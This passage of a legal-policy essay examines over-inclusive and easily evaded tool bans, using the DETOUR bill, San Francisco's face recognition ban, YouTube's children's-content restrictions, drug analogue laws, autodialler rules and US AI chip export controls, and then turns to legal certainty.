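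Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on other laws. Suppose fraud law already stops half the harmful uses, so that *q* falls to about 1 per cent. If 40 per cent of the remaining harm continued despite a ban, the ban would prevent 6 units of harm but cause 9.9 units of loss. It would therefore not be worthwhile, although it would have been without the fraud law.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real tool ban, so lawmakers cannot use the formula to judge one. It does show which facts they would need.

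### The DETOUR bill

Dickinson's main example of over-inclusion is the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2021. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million signed-in users in any 30-day period from dividing users into groups for "behavioral or psychological experiment or research" without the informed consent of every user involved.

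The bill defined such research to include any study of people's "overt or observable actions". Whether people click a blue button more often than a green one is an observable action, so nearly every A/B test would have counted. Companies would have needed users' consent, which they could not have obtained through their terms of service. Children under 13 could not have consented, so companies could not have run tests on them. Every 90 days, companies would have had to explain the purpose of the research to the users they had studied, and publish any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Each company would also have needed a review board with the power to block any experiment.

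Dickinson expects such requirements to stop much harmless testing. Users would refuse without much thought, and the tests that went ahead would have smaller and less representative samples. His examples are Google checking whether a new Gmail function annoys people, Amazon trying out a recommendation algorithm, and the language-learning company Duolingo finding out which reminders keep students practising. Companies also use A/B tests to find out how many advertisements people will tolerate, so he predicts that free services would earn less and improve more slowly.

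The 100-million-user threshold would have exempted most companies, including Duolingo until it reached that size. But it would not have helped separate harmful tests from harmless ones, because a test on a larger website can mislead more people and can also improve the service for more people.

The bill did contain a safe harbour, a course of action that the law promises to treat as compliant. An industry body could have issued guidance, and the FTC could not have acted against a company that relied on it in good faith. The guidance was to allow small changes in style, layout or text "derived from testing consumer preferences", unless their purpose was to obtain users' consent or data. The bill left unclear whether the tests behind those changes would still need everyone's consent.

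The 2021 bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021). The same senators later introduced the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), which also failed to become law. They kept the rule about dividing users into groups but limited it to research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". The rule would no longer cover an ordinary test of two Gmail layouts. Dickinson's 2024 article quotes the 2021 wording, so his criticism that the rule is over-inclusive applies much less to the later bill.

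The change illustrates Kaplow's point, because the senators improved the law's fit by making it more complex. They also made it less certain, since anyone can see whether a company has divided its users into groups, but deciding whether it designed an experiment to alter emotions takes judgment. For example, lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers a test of an animation that Duolingo hopes will make students feel proud of a week's practice.

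### San Francisco's ban on face recognition

San Francisco lawmakers had to correct an over-inclusive ban after passing it. In May 2019 the city became the first in the United States to prohibit government use of face surveillance, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The ban covered the police and other city departments. Federal agencies, businesses and private individuals could still use the technology, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reported.

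City staff then reviewed what they owned. Many carried city-issued iPhones with Face ID, which unlocks a phone when it recognises its owner. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) quotes a Wired article reporting that an aide to Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ban, said these phones were now illegal even with the feature turned off. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) pointed out that even cheaper phones and computers may include face recognition, so avoiding such devices would have been difficult.

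The city's legislature amended the ban that December by 11 votes to none. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), a department may keep a device with built-in face recognition if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer installed the function as a stock feature;
- the department did not acquire the device for that function;
- the device's other functions are necessary for essential city work;
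- nobody can delete the function;
- the department does not use it.

City employees may therefore carry the phones but may not unlock them with their faces. The law still forbids that harmless use, though the loss is small because they can type a passcode. In the inequality's terms, the amendment allowed the harmless use where *B* was large but not the one where it was close to zero.

The better-fitting rule also requires paperwork. Before buying a device that includes face recognition, a department must state in writing that it does not want the device for that purpose, that the device's other functions are necessary, and that no version is available without the technology. Each department that has such devices must also certify every year that it has complied.

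The ban stopped police uses as well. In January 2019, San Francisco's police began a 90-day trial of a system that searched mugshots by face. They switched off access when the trial ended, Engadget reported, and dismantled the servers once the ban took effect.

Officers could still ask other forces for help. The Washington Post reviewed police documents in 2024 and found that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face recognition searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. A regional intelligence centre ran some of them and police in neighbouring Daly City ran others, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, recorded 13 such requests to a neighbouring department.

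SFist's *Report SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban by just farming requests out* (2024) calls the San Francisco searches illegal, but the amended ordinance is less clear. It restricts information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and the other agencies used their own systems. However, the ordinance excuses a department that accidentally receives such information only if it did not request it, which suggests the drafters meant to forbid requests.

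If the five requests recorded in about five years were the only ones, little of the forbidden use continued by this route. The true number may be higher, since Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that police were using the technology without saying so. Bans outside San Francisco and Austin also leave room for police use. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and, as its title indicates, reported that police thought they could still use the technology.

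City bans on facial recognition remain part of American law and politics in 2026. The campaign coalition Ban the Scan lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as cities that have passed them, in *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. The campaign now also targets private businesses in New York City, where bills would broadly prohibit businesses open to the public from scanning customers' faces. In August 2026, the sponsors said the mayor's administration and a majority of the City Council supported the effort, according to Lane (2026) in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's "surveillance empire"*.

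The main target is the arena's owner, who has used face recognition to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue. A conduct rule could forbid venues to turn people away because of such lawsuits. It would also apply to a doorman who checked faces against a folder of photographs, but not to the many New York shops that scan faces for other purposes. Whether it should cover those shops too depends on what one thinks is wrong with scanning.

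### What a broad restriction cost on YouTube

Children's videos provide better evidence on the downsides of tool bans, because economists have measured the effect of restricting a tool with many uses there. American law bars online services for children under 13 from collecting their personal information without verifiable parental consent. Since 2013, the FTC has counted cookies and similar identifiers as personal information. Free services can rarely afford to verify parents' consent, so Johnson, Lin and colleagues call the law a de facto ban on personalised advertising in free children's content in *COPPAcalypse?* (2024).

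In September 2019 YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken this law. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements with videos made for children. It also switched off features such as comments, playlists and subscriber notifications on those videos.

Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared channels that had made children's videos before the settlement with those that had made none. For each group, they measured how output and viewing changed after the restrictions began, and subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise or fall in YouTube's popularity.

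The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that the restrictions led children's channels to produce 18 per cent less content, and that views fell by 20 per cent. Quality also declined, with the proportion of original material down 9 per cent, captions written by hand down 28 per cent, and viewers' ratings down 9 per cent.

According to the earlier working paper, small channels cut production more than large ones, and views of the most popular quarter of channels did not change significantly. Channels that had made both children's videos and other kinds reduced the children's share of their output by 36 per cent. One likely reason is lost advertising income. When some creators had experimented with turning off personalised advertising, their advertising prices had fallen by 60 to 90 per cent.

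These losses are large, but they are hard to attribute to a single restriction. YouTube removed personalised advertising and other features together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Johnson and colleagues note that switching off all personalisation may exceed what the law requires, and Collins points out in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some terms of the settlement itself went beyond the law. The comparison also overstates the fall in views if children who lost interest in one group of channels started watching the other, because that shift would lower views in the first group and raise them in the second.

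Other research suggests that a restriction's effect on harmless uses depends on how strictly companies comply. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of Europe's general privacy law that found no effect on how much content websites provided. They suggest that this may be because the websites changed little and fell short of what the law required. A restriction that companies widely ignore would seem to disrupt harmless uses very little, but it would also prevent little harm.

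Dickinson cites the YouTube study as evidence that restricting data-driven tools makes online products worse. The study supports this claim, though it concerns personalisation, not A/B testing. It does not measure how much privacy children gained, so it cannot show whether the restriction was worthwhile.

### Who decides which uses are harmless?

People who wanted the YouTube restrictions would object to treating the earlier personalisation as harmless. In *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*, Fairplay, a group behind the original complaint, accuses Google of "knowingly and illegally profiting off of kids' personal data". If collecting the data is itself the harm, every personalised advertisement shown to a child is a harmful use. In the inequality, *q* becomes 1 and the right-hand side becomes zero. The missing videos are then part of what is lost in stopping a harm, and the restriction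 is not over-inclusive.

Whether a law is over-inclusive depends on its purpose, so the same dispute arises over the DETOUR bill. Dickinson judges it as a law against deception, and a harmless Gmail test plainly falls outside that purpose. But the full title of the 2021 bill lists two aims, prohibiting "exploitative and deceptive practices" and promoting consumer welfare in the use of behavioural research. Someone who thinks companies should not experiment on people without asking them would say the law should cover the Gmail test, however useful the results.

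Supporters and critics of San Francisco's ban disagreed in the same way. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California said the city had declared face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy", according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use of public facial biometrics*. On that view, the mugshot trial was exactly what the ban should have stopped. A critic named Castro, quoted in the same article, warned that the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology", and he would count the trial among the losses.

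Even if every use is harmful, some uses can also do good. A camera that scans a thousand passers-by may intrude on all of them and still find a missing child. *H* in the inequality is therefore the harm minus any good. People who agree that every scan intrudes on someone's privacy can still disagree about whether the intrusion outweighs the benefit.

The purpose lawmakers choose can also have legal consequences. Schuett notes that European Union measures must not go further than their objectives require, and that regulations can be invalid if they violate principles like this one. This gives lawmakers a reason to describe their aims broadly. A court can ask why a statute meant to stop deception covers honest uses. But if the statute's purpose is to stop all use of the tool, it can't be called over-inclusive unless someone first challenges that purpose.

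Some applications of a ban are mistakes under any reading of its purpose. A city iPhone with Face ID switched off does not put anyone under surveillance, and Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ban, sponsored the amendment to allow it.

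## How do harmful uses escape a tool ban?

When Congress was creating the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, the bill's main sponsor, Senator Francis Newlands, defended its vague wording in a speech that Dickinson quotes. He said that defining every dishonest trade practice was a "hopeless task" because the practices would "appear in some other form to-morrow".

People can get round a tool ban without breaking it by switching to a different tool, as when a swindler who may not use an autodialler sends emails instead. They can also design around the ban, changing the product just enough that the law's wording no longer covers it but it still serves the same purpose. For example, a chemist might alter part of a banned drug's molecule.

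Both routes raise *s*, the share of the harm that continues despite a ban. If the replacement is more dangerous than the original, *s* can exceed 1, which means the ban increases the harm it was meant to reduce.

Suppliers' success in designing around a ban depends on how quickly they can change the product compared with how quickly lawmakers can change the law. Suppose lawmakers need *L* months to ban a new variant, and suppliers then need *D* months to release the next one. A lawful variant is on sale for *L* months out of every *L + D*. If *L* is 12 and *D* is 1, that is 92 per cent of the time. Halving *L* to 6 reduces the share only to 86 per cent. If *L* stays at 12 but lawmakers define the product so broadly that a redesign takes a year, the share falls to 50 per cent. Suppliers who prepare the next variant in advance reduce *D* to zero, so a lawful variant is always on sale.

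Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats this as a "pacing problem". Before issuing a rule, American agencies must complete many analyses and reviews and prepare for many lawsuits, so a rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. He expects judges applying broad standards to respond faster. The histories of drug schedules, autodiallers and AI chips only partly support his view.

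### Drugs

In the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, Congress listed drugs by name in five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. According to Dickinson, federal agents had early success against dealers in cocaine, marijuana and heroin. Suppliers then began making synthetic drugs that had the same effects. These drugs were legal to make and sell because they were not on the schedules.

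In 1986, 16 years after the Controlled Substances Act, Congress passed the Analogue Act, which treats substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs as Schedule I drugs if they are meant for human consumption. In practice, prosecutors prove that a substance is similar in both its chemical structure and its effect on the nervous system, although a seller's claims about the effect can be enough to establish the second.

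This standard covers molecules nobody had imagined in 1986, but prosecutors dislike it. The Justice Department has called analogue cases fact-intensive and burdensome, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which adds that some synthetic drugs may fail the test because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several classes of drug. In *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the Government Accountability Office reports that officials described the trials as a "battle of the experts." Testing the drugs on people would be unethical, so each side's experts have to extrapolate, and a jury has to choose between them. Officials cited one substance that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third.

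Some prosecutors therefore avoid the Act when they can. If a dealer also sold a scheduled drug, they charge him for that drug instead, even though the sentence may be lighter. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 federal cases involving fentanyl analogues also involved a Schedule I drug.

The Act left open what a seller had to know, and the Supreme Court settled the question only 29 years later, in *McFadden v. United States* (2015; opinion reproduced on FindLaw). Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders whose effects resemble those of cocaine and methamphetamine. He had evidently considered the law, since some of his labels stated that the contents were "not for human consumption", and others that the product did not contain certain listed drugs or their analogues.

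The trial judge let the jury convict McFadden without finding that he knew the powders were controlled. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the features that make it an analogue. This made violations of the standard harder to prove. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the judge's mistake had mattered. McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague on a looser reading. The Court left the standard in place, replying that the statute was clear about knowledge and that requiring knowledge reduces vagueness anyway.

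Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, doubted that knowing a drug's name shows that someone knows its legal status. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is controlled. The answer is hydrocodone. Even when a law lists the drugs it controls, people who don't check the list may not know which drugs are on it.

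The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added drugs to the schedules one at a time. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that even a temporary listing usually took more than a year, because the agency had to document the harm a new drug did or might do, often from very little data. Between January 2016 and January 2018, the DEA identified 26 new relatives of fentanyl, the opioid behind much of the American overdose crisis. At that rate, about a dozen more would appear while the agency was listing one.

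In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Congress extended the order several times, then made it permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing one of the molecule's rings or attaching certain groups of atoms. The government may publish a list of covered substances, but a drug that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't listed.

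The class listing is a rule, even though it covers drugs that do not exist yet, because Congress settled its content in advance and a chemist can apply it by checking a molecule's structure, without determining the drug's effects. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports that the class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects.

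The 2025 Act bans substances by chemical structure alone, which makes it simple but over-inclusive in a way that the Analogue Act is not, because similar molecules can have opposite effects. A researcher reminded GAO that naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to a controlled drug. Civil-rights groups worried that people would go to prison over substances that do nothing, since defendants can no longer argue about a substance's effect. The 2025 Act also lacks the fast process that other bills would have created for removing harmless substances from Schedule I.

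Counts of unscheduled fentanyl analogues overstate the fall in reports after the temporary order of 2018. Police laboratories reported analogues that were not yet on the schedules 7,058 times in 2016 and 2017 and 787 times in the next two years, a fall of 89 per cent. But the later count excludes 11 analogues that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the order, which laboratories reported another 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including them reduces the fall to roughly 17 per cent.

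The number of new analogues is better evidence. The DEA identified 12 in the 30 months after the order, compared with 26 in the 25 months before it, and the later ones were much rarer on the street. This would be expected if chemists no longer had a reason to keep altering fentanyl. But China, the source of much of the supply, imposed its own class-wide controls in May 2019, and GAO did not try to estimate how much of the change was due to either country's law.

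A ban defined by fentanyl's chemical structure does not cover opioids with a different structure, so suppliers can switch to those. One such group is the nitazenes, which pharmaceutical researchers first developed in the 1950s and which can be as potent as fentanyl or more so. Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) counted 43 laboratory reports of nitazenes in the United States in 2019 and 1,905 in 2024, and most of the increase had happened by 2021. Isotonitazene made up 98 per cent of the reports in 2019, but by 2024 metonitazene and protonitazene each made up about 30 per cent.

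The DEA's threat assessment *Nitazenes* (2025) describes suppliers introducing new nitazenes when a listing makes the current ones riskier to sell. It is less clear that the fentanyl rule first drove them to nitazenes. The timing fits, but more than half of the blood and other samples in which Zhu and colleagues found a nitazene also contained fentanyl, which means many dealers were mixing the two.

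The United States was still listing nitazenes by name in 2025, when the DEA's *Nitazenes* web page recorded a new temporary order. China went further that July and controlled them by their core structure, according to *Weekly Briefing Issue 292* (2026) from NDEWS, an American drug-monitoring network. The Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) warned health authorities that by the end of 2025 nitazenes were in decline and another family of opioids, the "orphines", was replacing them. *L* was long for nitazenes, but *D* was a few months once China acted.

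Brorphine, the first orphine to attract attention, appeared in Europe around 2019, and several governments quickly banned it. *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats*, from the forensic research centre CFSRE, concludes that this response "appears to have accelerated structural diversification", meaning that the bans seem to have made new variants emerge faster.

The United Kingdom tried to stop chemists from evading drug bans with new compounds by listing the substances it allows instead of those it forbids. Since May 2016, the Psychoactive Substances Act has forbidden people to make or supply, for human consumption, any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, unless it is exempt. Alcohol, caffeine and medicines are exempt, and an older statute covers drugs such as heroin. A chemist therefore cannot escape the ban by altering a drug's molecule unless the change removes its psychoactive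 effect.

One of the government's stated aims was to end the game of "cat and mouse", and the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) checked whether it had succeeded. Open sales ended. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling the drugs, and most British websites withdrew them before the Act took effect. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly among those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thought the Act was probably responsible, because drug use as a whole had not fallen and people seemed no less willing to admit to using these drugs.

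Other results were worse. Street dealers became the main source, particularly of synthetic cannabinoids. Use of these drugs remained widespread in prisons and rose in some places. Qualitative studies suggested that some vulnerable users had gone back to traditional drugs. Deaths fell in England and Wales but increased significantly in Scotland. Since the ban applied to the whole country at once, the Home Office had no comparison group, and it warned against confidently attributing any of these changes to the Act.

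New drugs also kept appearing, though the evidence came from a small number of samples. The Home Office offered two explanations. Penalties under the older drug statute are heavier, so a chemist still gains by making drugs that aren't on its list, even if the general ban covers them. The market is also global, so chemists may be designing drugs to avoid another country's law. If the second explanation is right, no British definition could have stopped them.

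The general ban caused less trouble in court than the Analogue Act. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide was a medicine, or that nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids weren't psychoactive, but they lost. British prosecutors have to prove that a drug has an effect, which is simpler than proving that its structure and effect are both similar to another drug's, as the Analogue Act requires.

### Autodiallers

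When Congress defined an autodialler by its "random or sequential number generator" in 1991, telemarketers had machines that generated phone numbers at random or in order.

Telemarketers gave up random dialling because it was inefficient, so they didn't need to evade the Act. By the early 2000s it was cheaper to call a list of likely customers, using software called a predictive dialler that worked through the list and connected whoever answered to an available agent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 2003 that predictive diallers counted as autodiallers. Courts later disagreed on the question, which mattered financially because the Act lets people sue for $500 to $1,500 per call. Some vendors responded to the uncertainty by building systems in which a clerk clicked a mouse to launch each call, so that they could argue a human had dialled.

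The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but kept receiving texts about attempts to log in to one, probably because a previous owner of his number had registered it. Facebook had sent the texts automatically to a stored number. The Court held unanimously that equipment is an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. A broader reading would have covered practically every smartphone, since they can all store and dial numbers.

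So the 1991 definition no longer described the machines that most businesses used, and it had taken 30 years to establish this for certain. Congress has not replaced it. Florida acted within three months, restricting sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. That wording covered so much ordinary equipment that businesses faced many class actions, and two years later, in 2023, the state narrowed it to "selection and dialing".

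The federal Act's other phrase, "an artificial or prerecorded voice", has lasted much better. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. The FCC ruled 18 days later that AI-generated voices are artificial. It did not need a new statute, because Congress had described what the person answering the phone would hear. The definition of an autodialler instead describes how the caller's machine works, which the caller can change without the recipient noticing.

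Trial judges hearing private lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's view that a cloned voice is artificial. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that they may interpret the Act for themselves. A judge seems very unlikely to disagree with the FCC about cloned voices, but a company with a less obvious case has a new reason to argue that the Act doesn't cover its calls.

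Robocall totals are a poor measure of the effect of *Duguid*. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include both scams and pharmacy reminders. They also include recorded calls to mobile phones, which still needed consent after the ruling, whatever equipment placed them. The ruling mattered most for texts and for calls by live agents. An unwanted text sent from a stored list escapes the restrictions on number generators and recorded voices because it uses neither, although a separate do-not-call list still protects people from some sales texts.

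### AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. It drew the line with two numbers, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992.
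- **A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. The A100 reached exactly 600.

About a month later, Nvidia was selling a substitute, the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but a lower transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company also reduced the transfer rate of its newer and much faster H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. Slowing down one part of an existing chip is far easier than designing a new one.

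The Commerce Department responded a year later, in October 2023. It dropped the transfer-rate test, so that any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also began to count performance per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small, dense chips to get the same power. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping to China any chip in an intermediate tier, which generally began at 2,400.

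Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. Her warning in effect added a standard to the rule, because it applied even to chips that met every published limit. Her department still allowed the H20, which Nvidia had built to satisfy the rule. In April 2025, about 18 months after the rule was issued, the next administration told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

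By then the lawmakers were changing their minds about the purpose of the restrictions. In July 2025 the administration said it would allow H20 sales after all, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review of such exports. Nvidia had not designed the H200 to avoid the restrictions. Its processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the limit that had kept out the A100.

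Nvidia got around the 2022 threshold within weeks by redesigning its chips, but the threshold may still have done some good, because the redesigned A800 is worse for training than the A100. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 redesigned H800s. Its engineers reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and complained that this limited computation speed. They also wrote special low-level code to keep data moving.

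Twenty units out of 132 is 15 per cent, but not all of that loss can be attributed to the American rule. Some of the traffic ran between servers, over network links that the threshold did not slow, and engineers with unrestricted chips also use some computing power for communication. DeepSeek still trained a model that competed with leading American ones at the time. The company seems to have lost some computing power to the slower connection and needed a lot of skilled labour to work around it, which a weaker team might not have had.

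The 2023 revision hindered training more. The H20 performs about 15 per cent as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so a company would need six or seven H20s to match the raw computation of one H100. But the thresholds did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users' questions, so the redesigned chip was good for running models even though it was poor for building them. This became a bigger problem for the US government as companies used more of their computing power to run models.

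Chinese companies could also switch to chips from Huawei or other domestic makers, or rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, since the rules of 2022 and 2023 covered exporting hardware but not using it remotely. Others smuggled chips in. These routes also have drawbacks in expense, quality or risk, and imposing such drawbacks is the most that a threshold of this kind can be expected to do.

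### Reach, proof and speed

Dickinson infers from the drug laws that rules against deceptive techniques will do even worse than rules against drugs, because contracts and sales talk are easier to vary than molecules. The comparison is persuasive for a ban on particular wording or screen layouts, where *D* is perhaps an afternoon, but weaker for rules in general. The class listing of fentanyl-related substances and the words "artificial voice" are both more or less rules, and both cover variants that their drafters had never seen. The 1970 schedules and the autodialler definition were easy to escape because they described a detail that suppliers could change without spoiling the product.

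A law that describes the effect is harder to escape, because buyers are paying for that effect. But prosecutors then have to prove the effect, and the Analogue Act shows how much work that can take. Britain's ban suggests that this burden matters less for some targets than for others. The Home Office counted only about 270 prosecutions, fewer than the number of shops that had stopped selling. Shops had fixed addresses, leases and owners who wanted to avoid arrest, so the threat of prosecution was usually enough. Dealers in fentanyl analogues in the United States were already risking long sentences, so the government had to win its cases one by one.

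The same uncertainty also affects companies that try to comply. Nvidia could calculate exactly whether the H20 met the 2023 rule, but it could not predict whether officials would tolerate the chip. A firm in that position may stay well below the legal limit, as Raimondo wanted, or it may build right up to the limit and risk losing billions.

In these histories, agencies adapted faster than courts, contrary to Dickinson's expectation that courts will keep up where rule-makers fall behind. The Commerce Department rewrote its chip rule in a year, and the FCC dealt with cloned voices in under three weeks. The Supreme Court took 29 years to say what a seller of analogues must know. Congress was also slow, taking 16 years to respond to the first designer drugs and more than seven to make the fentanyl listing permanent. But the DEA's temporary order was already in force during those seven years,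 because Congress had given the agency power to act first. A rule can keep up with a changing product if somebody has the authority to amend it quickly, but only Congress could amend the 1991 definition of an autodialler.

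## Do tool bans give firms certainty?

Dickinson argues that bans on tools give firms little assurance that obeying the rules will protect them from government action. Without that assurance, a firm cannot plan around even a clear rule. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet every published limit, but officials later stopped its sale to China.

### What certainty is worth

Certainty reduces what firms spend on legal advice, one of the costs Kaplow counted. It also lets them learn the law before they spend money they cannot recover. Dickinson gives the example of carmakers, which have historically preferred precise safety rules to the judge-made requirement that products be "reasonably safe". A manufacturer can check a car against an airbag rule while still designing it. Under the general requirement, it may already have built the factory by the time a jury decides whether the design is reasonably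 safe.

Suppose a product costs $6 million to develop and will bring in $10 million if it is lawful and nothing if it is not. A firm that puts the chance of it being lawful at 50 per cent expects $5 million in revenue, so it drops the project. If the firm could learn the answer first, it would make $4 million half the time and spend nothing the other half. Certainty is therefore worth an average of $2 million to this firm. Much of the benefit can come from learning early that a product is unlawful. A more optimistic firm would have developed the product without knowing, so finding out early that it was unlawful would save the firm $6 million.

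Firms can also find out in advance what some standards allow. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows dumping where "reasonable", the manufacturer probably has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the standard is simply what other firms in the trade do, learning their practice may take less effort than reading a complicated rule. Such a standard is less helpful for a new technology, because the trade may not have settled on a practice yet.

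### How uncertainty changes behaviour

Legal uncertainty can make firms too careful or too careless. Calfee and Craswell's working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) models a firm that does not know how much care a court will require. The firm chooses the level of care that minimises its total cost, which is the cost of the care plus the chance of liability multiplied by the penalty.

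Extra care reduces the harm a firm must pay for if a court holds it liable, and it also makes liability less likely. The lower chance of liability can lead the firm to take more care than is worthwhile for society. But the firm may also escape liability for harm it does cause, which encourages it to take too little care.

Let *x* be how risky the firm's behaviour is, *L(x)* the harm it does, and *F(x)* the chance that a court will set the limit below *x*. *L′* and *F′* are how fast each of these rises with *x*. If *x\** is the best level for society, the firm has a reason to be more cautious than that when

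*F′(x\*) × L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*)*.

The left side is what the firm gains from a lower chance of paying, and the right side is the part of the reduction in harm that the firm ignores because it might not have had to pay.

The silent telemarketing calls illustrate this, again with invented figures. Suppose that limiting silences to *x* seconds costs a firm $25,000 × (4 − *x*)² a year, and that the silences do $25,000 × *x*² of harm. The total is lowest at two seconds, when each cost is $100,000. If a court finds the silences too long, the firm pays for all the harm. The firm knows only that the court's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range.

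| Where the limit might be | Silence the firm chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2 seconds | 2.00 seconds |
| 1.75 to 2.25 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | 1.81 seconds |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 2.00 seconds |
| 0 to 4 seconds | 2.19 seconds |

When the range is narrow, a slightly shorter silence makes liability much less likely, so the firm keeps a safety margin. The same change barely affects the risk when the range is wide, so the firm takes too little care.

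The firm also takes less care when enforcement is rare. If only half of violations lead to a case, the firm still keeps to a known limit of two seconds. But if the limit could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, the firm allows 2.15 seconds instead of 1.81. If only one violation in five leads to a case, the firm ignores even the known limit and allows 3.33 seconds.

The firm's caution in this example depends on how sharply the penalty jumps at the limit. Calfee and Craswell also considered a law under which violators pay only for the harm they do beyond the limit. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so a firm has no reason to keep a margin, and the only effect of uncertainty is that the firm takes too little care.

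If one offender in four gets caught, economists often suggest multiplying the penalty by four. Calfee and Craswell found that this works when violators pay only for the extra harm. When violators pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller and can be less than one.

Firms have a stronger interest in clarity than society does. If the limit is uncertain and lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, the telemarketer's costs average about $145,000, compared with $100,000 under a known limit of two seconds. The firm would even prefer a known limit of 1.6 seconds, which would cost it $144,000. But the combined cost of care and harm would be $208,000 under that limit, compared with $202,000 under the vague law. The firm's interest differs from society's because most of what the firm loses through uncertainty is compensation that goes to other people. Society would be worse off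 with the clear limit unless it saved enough on lawyers and courts.

Baker and Raskolnikov use similar reasoning in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A firm's request for a clear rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule would benefit everyone.

Reputation may lead to over-compliance too. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, argues that people who cannot tell which acts will satisfy a standard try to look like someone a court would approve of. Under a rule, they can do anything it does not specifically prohibit, and some will follow its wording in ways that defeat its purpose. Posner described his points as speculative, but Nvidia's redesigned chips fit his point about rules.

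### Montana without a speed limit

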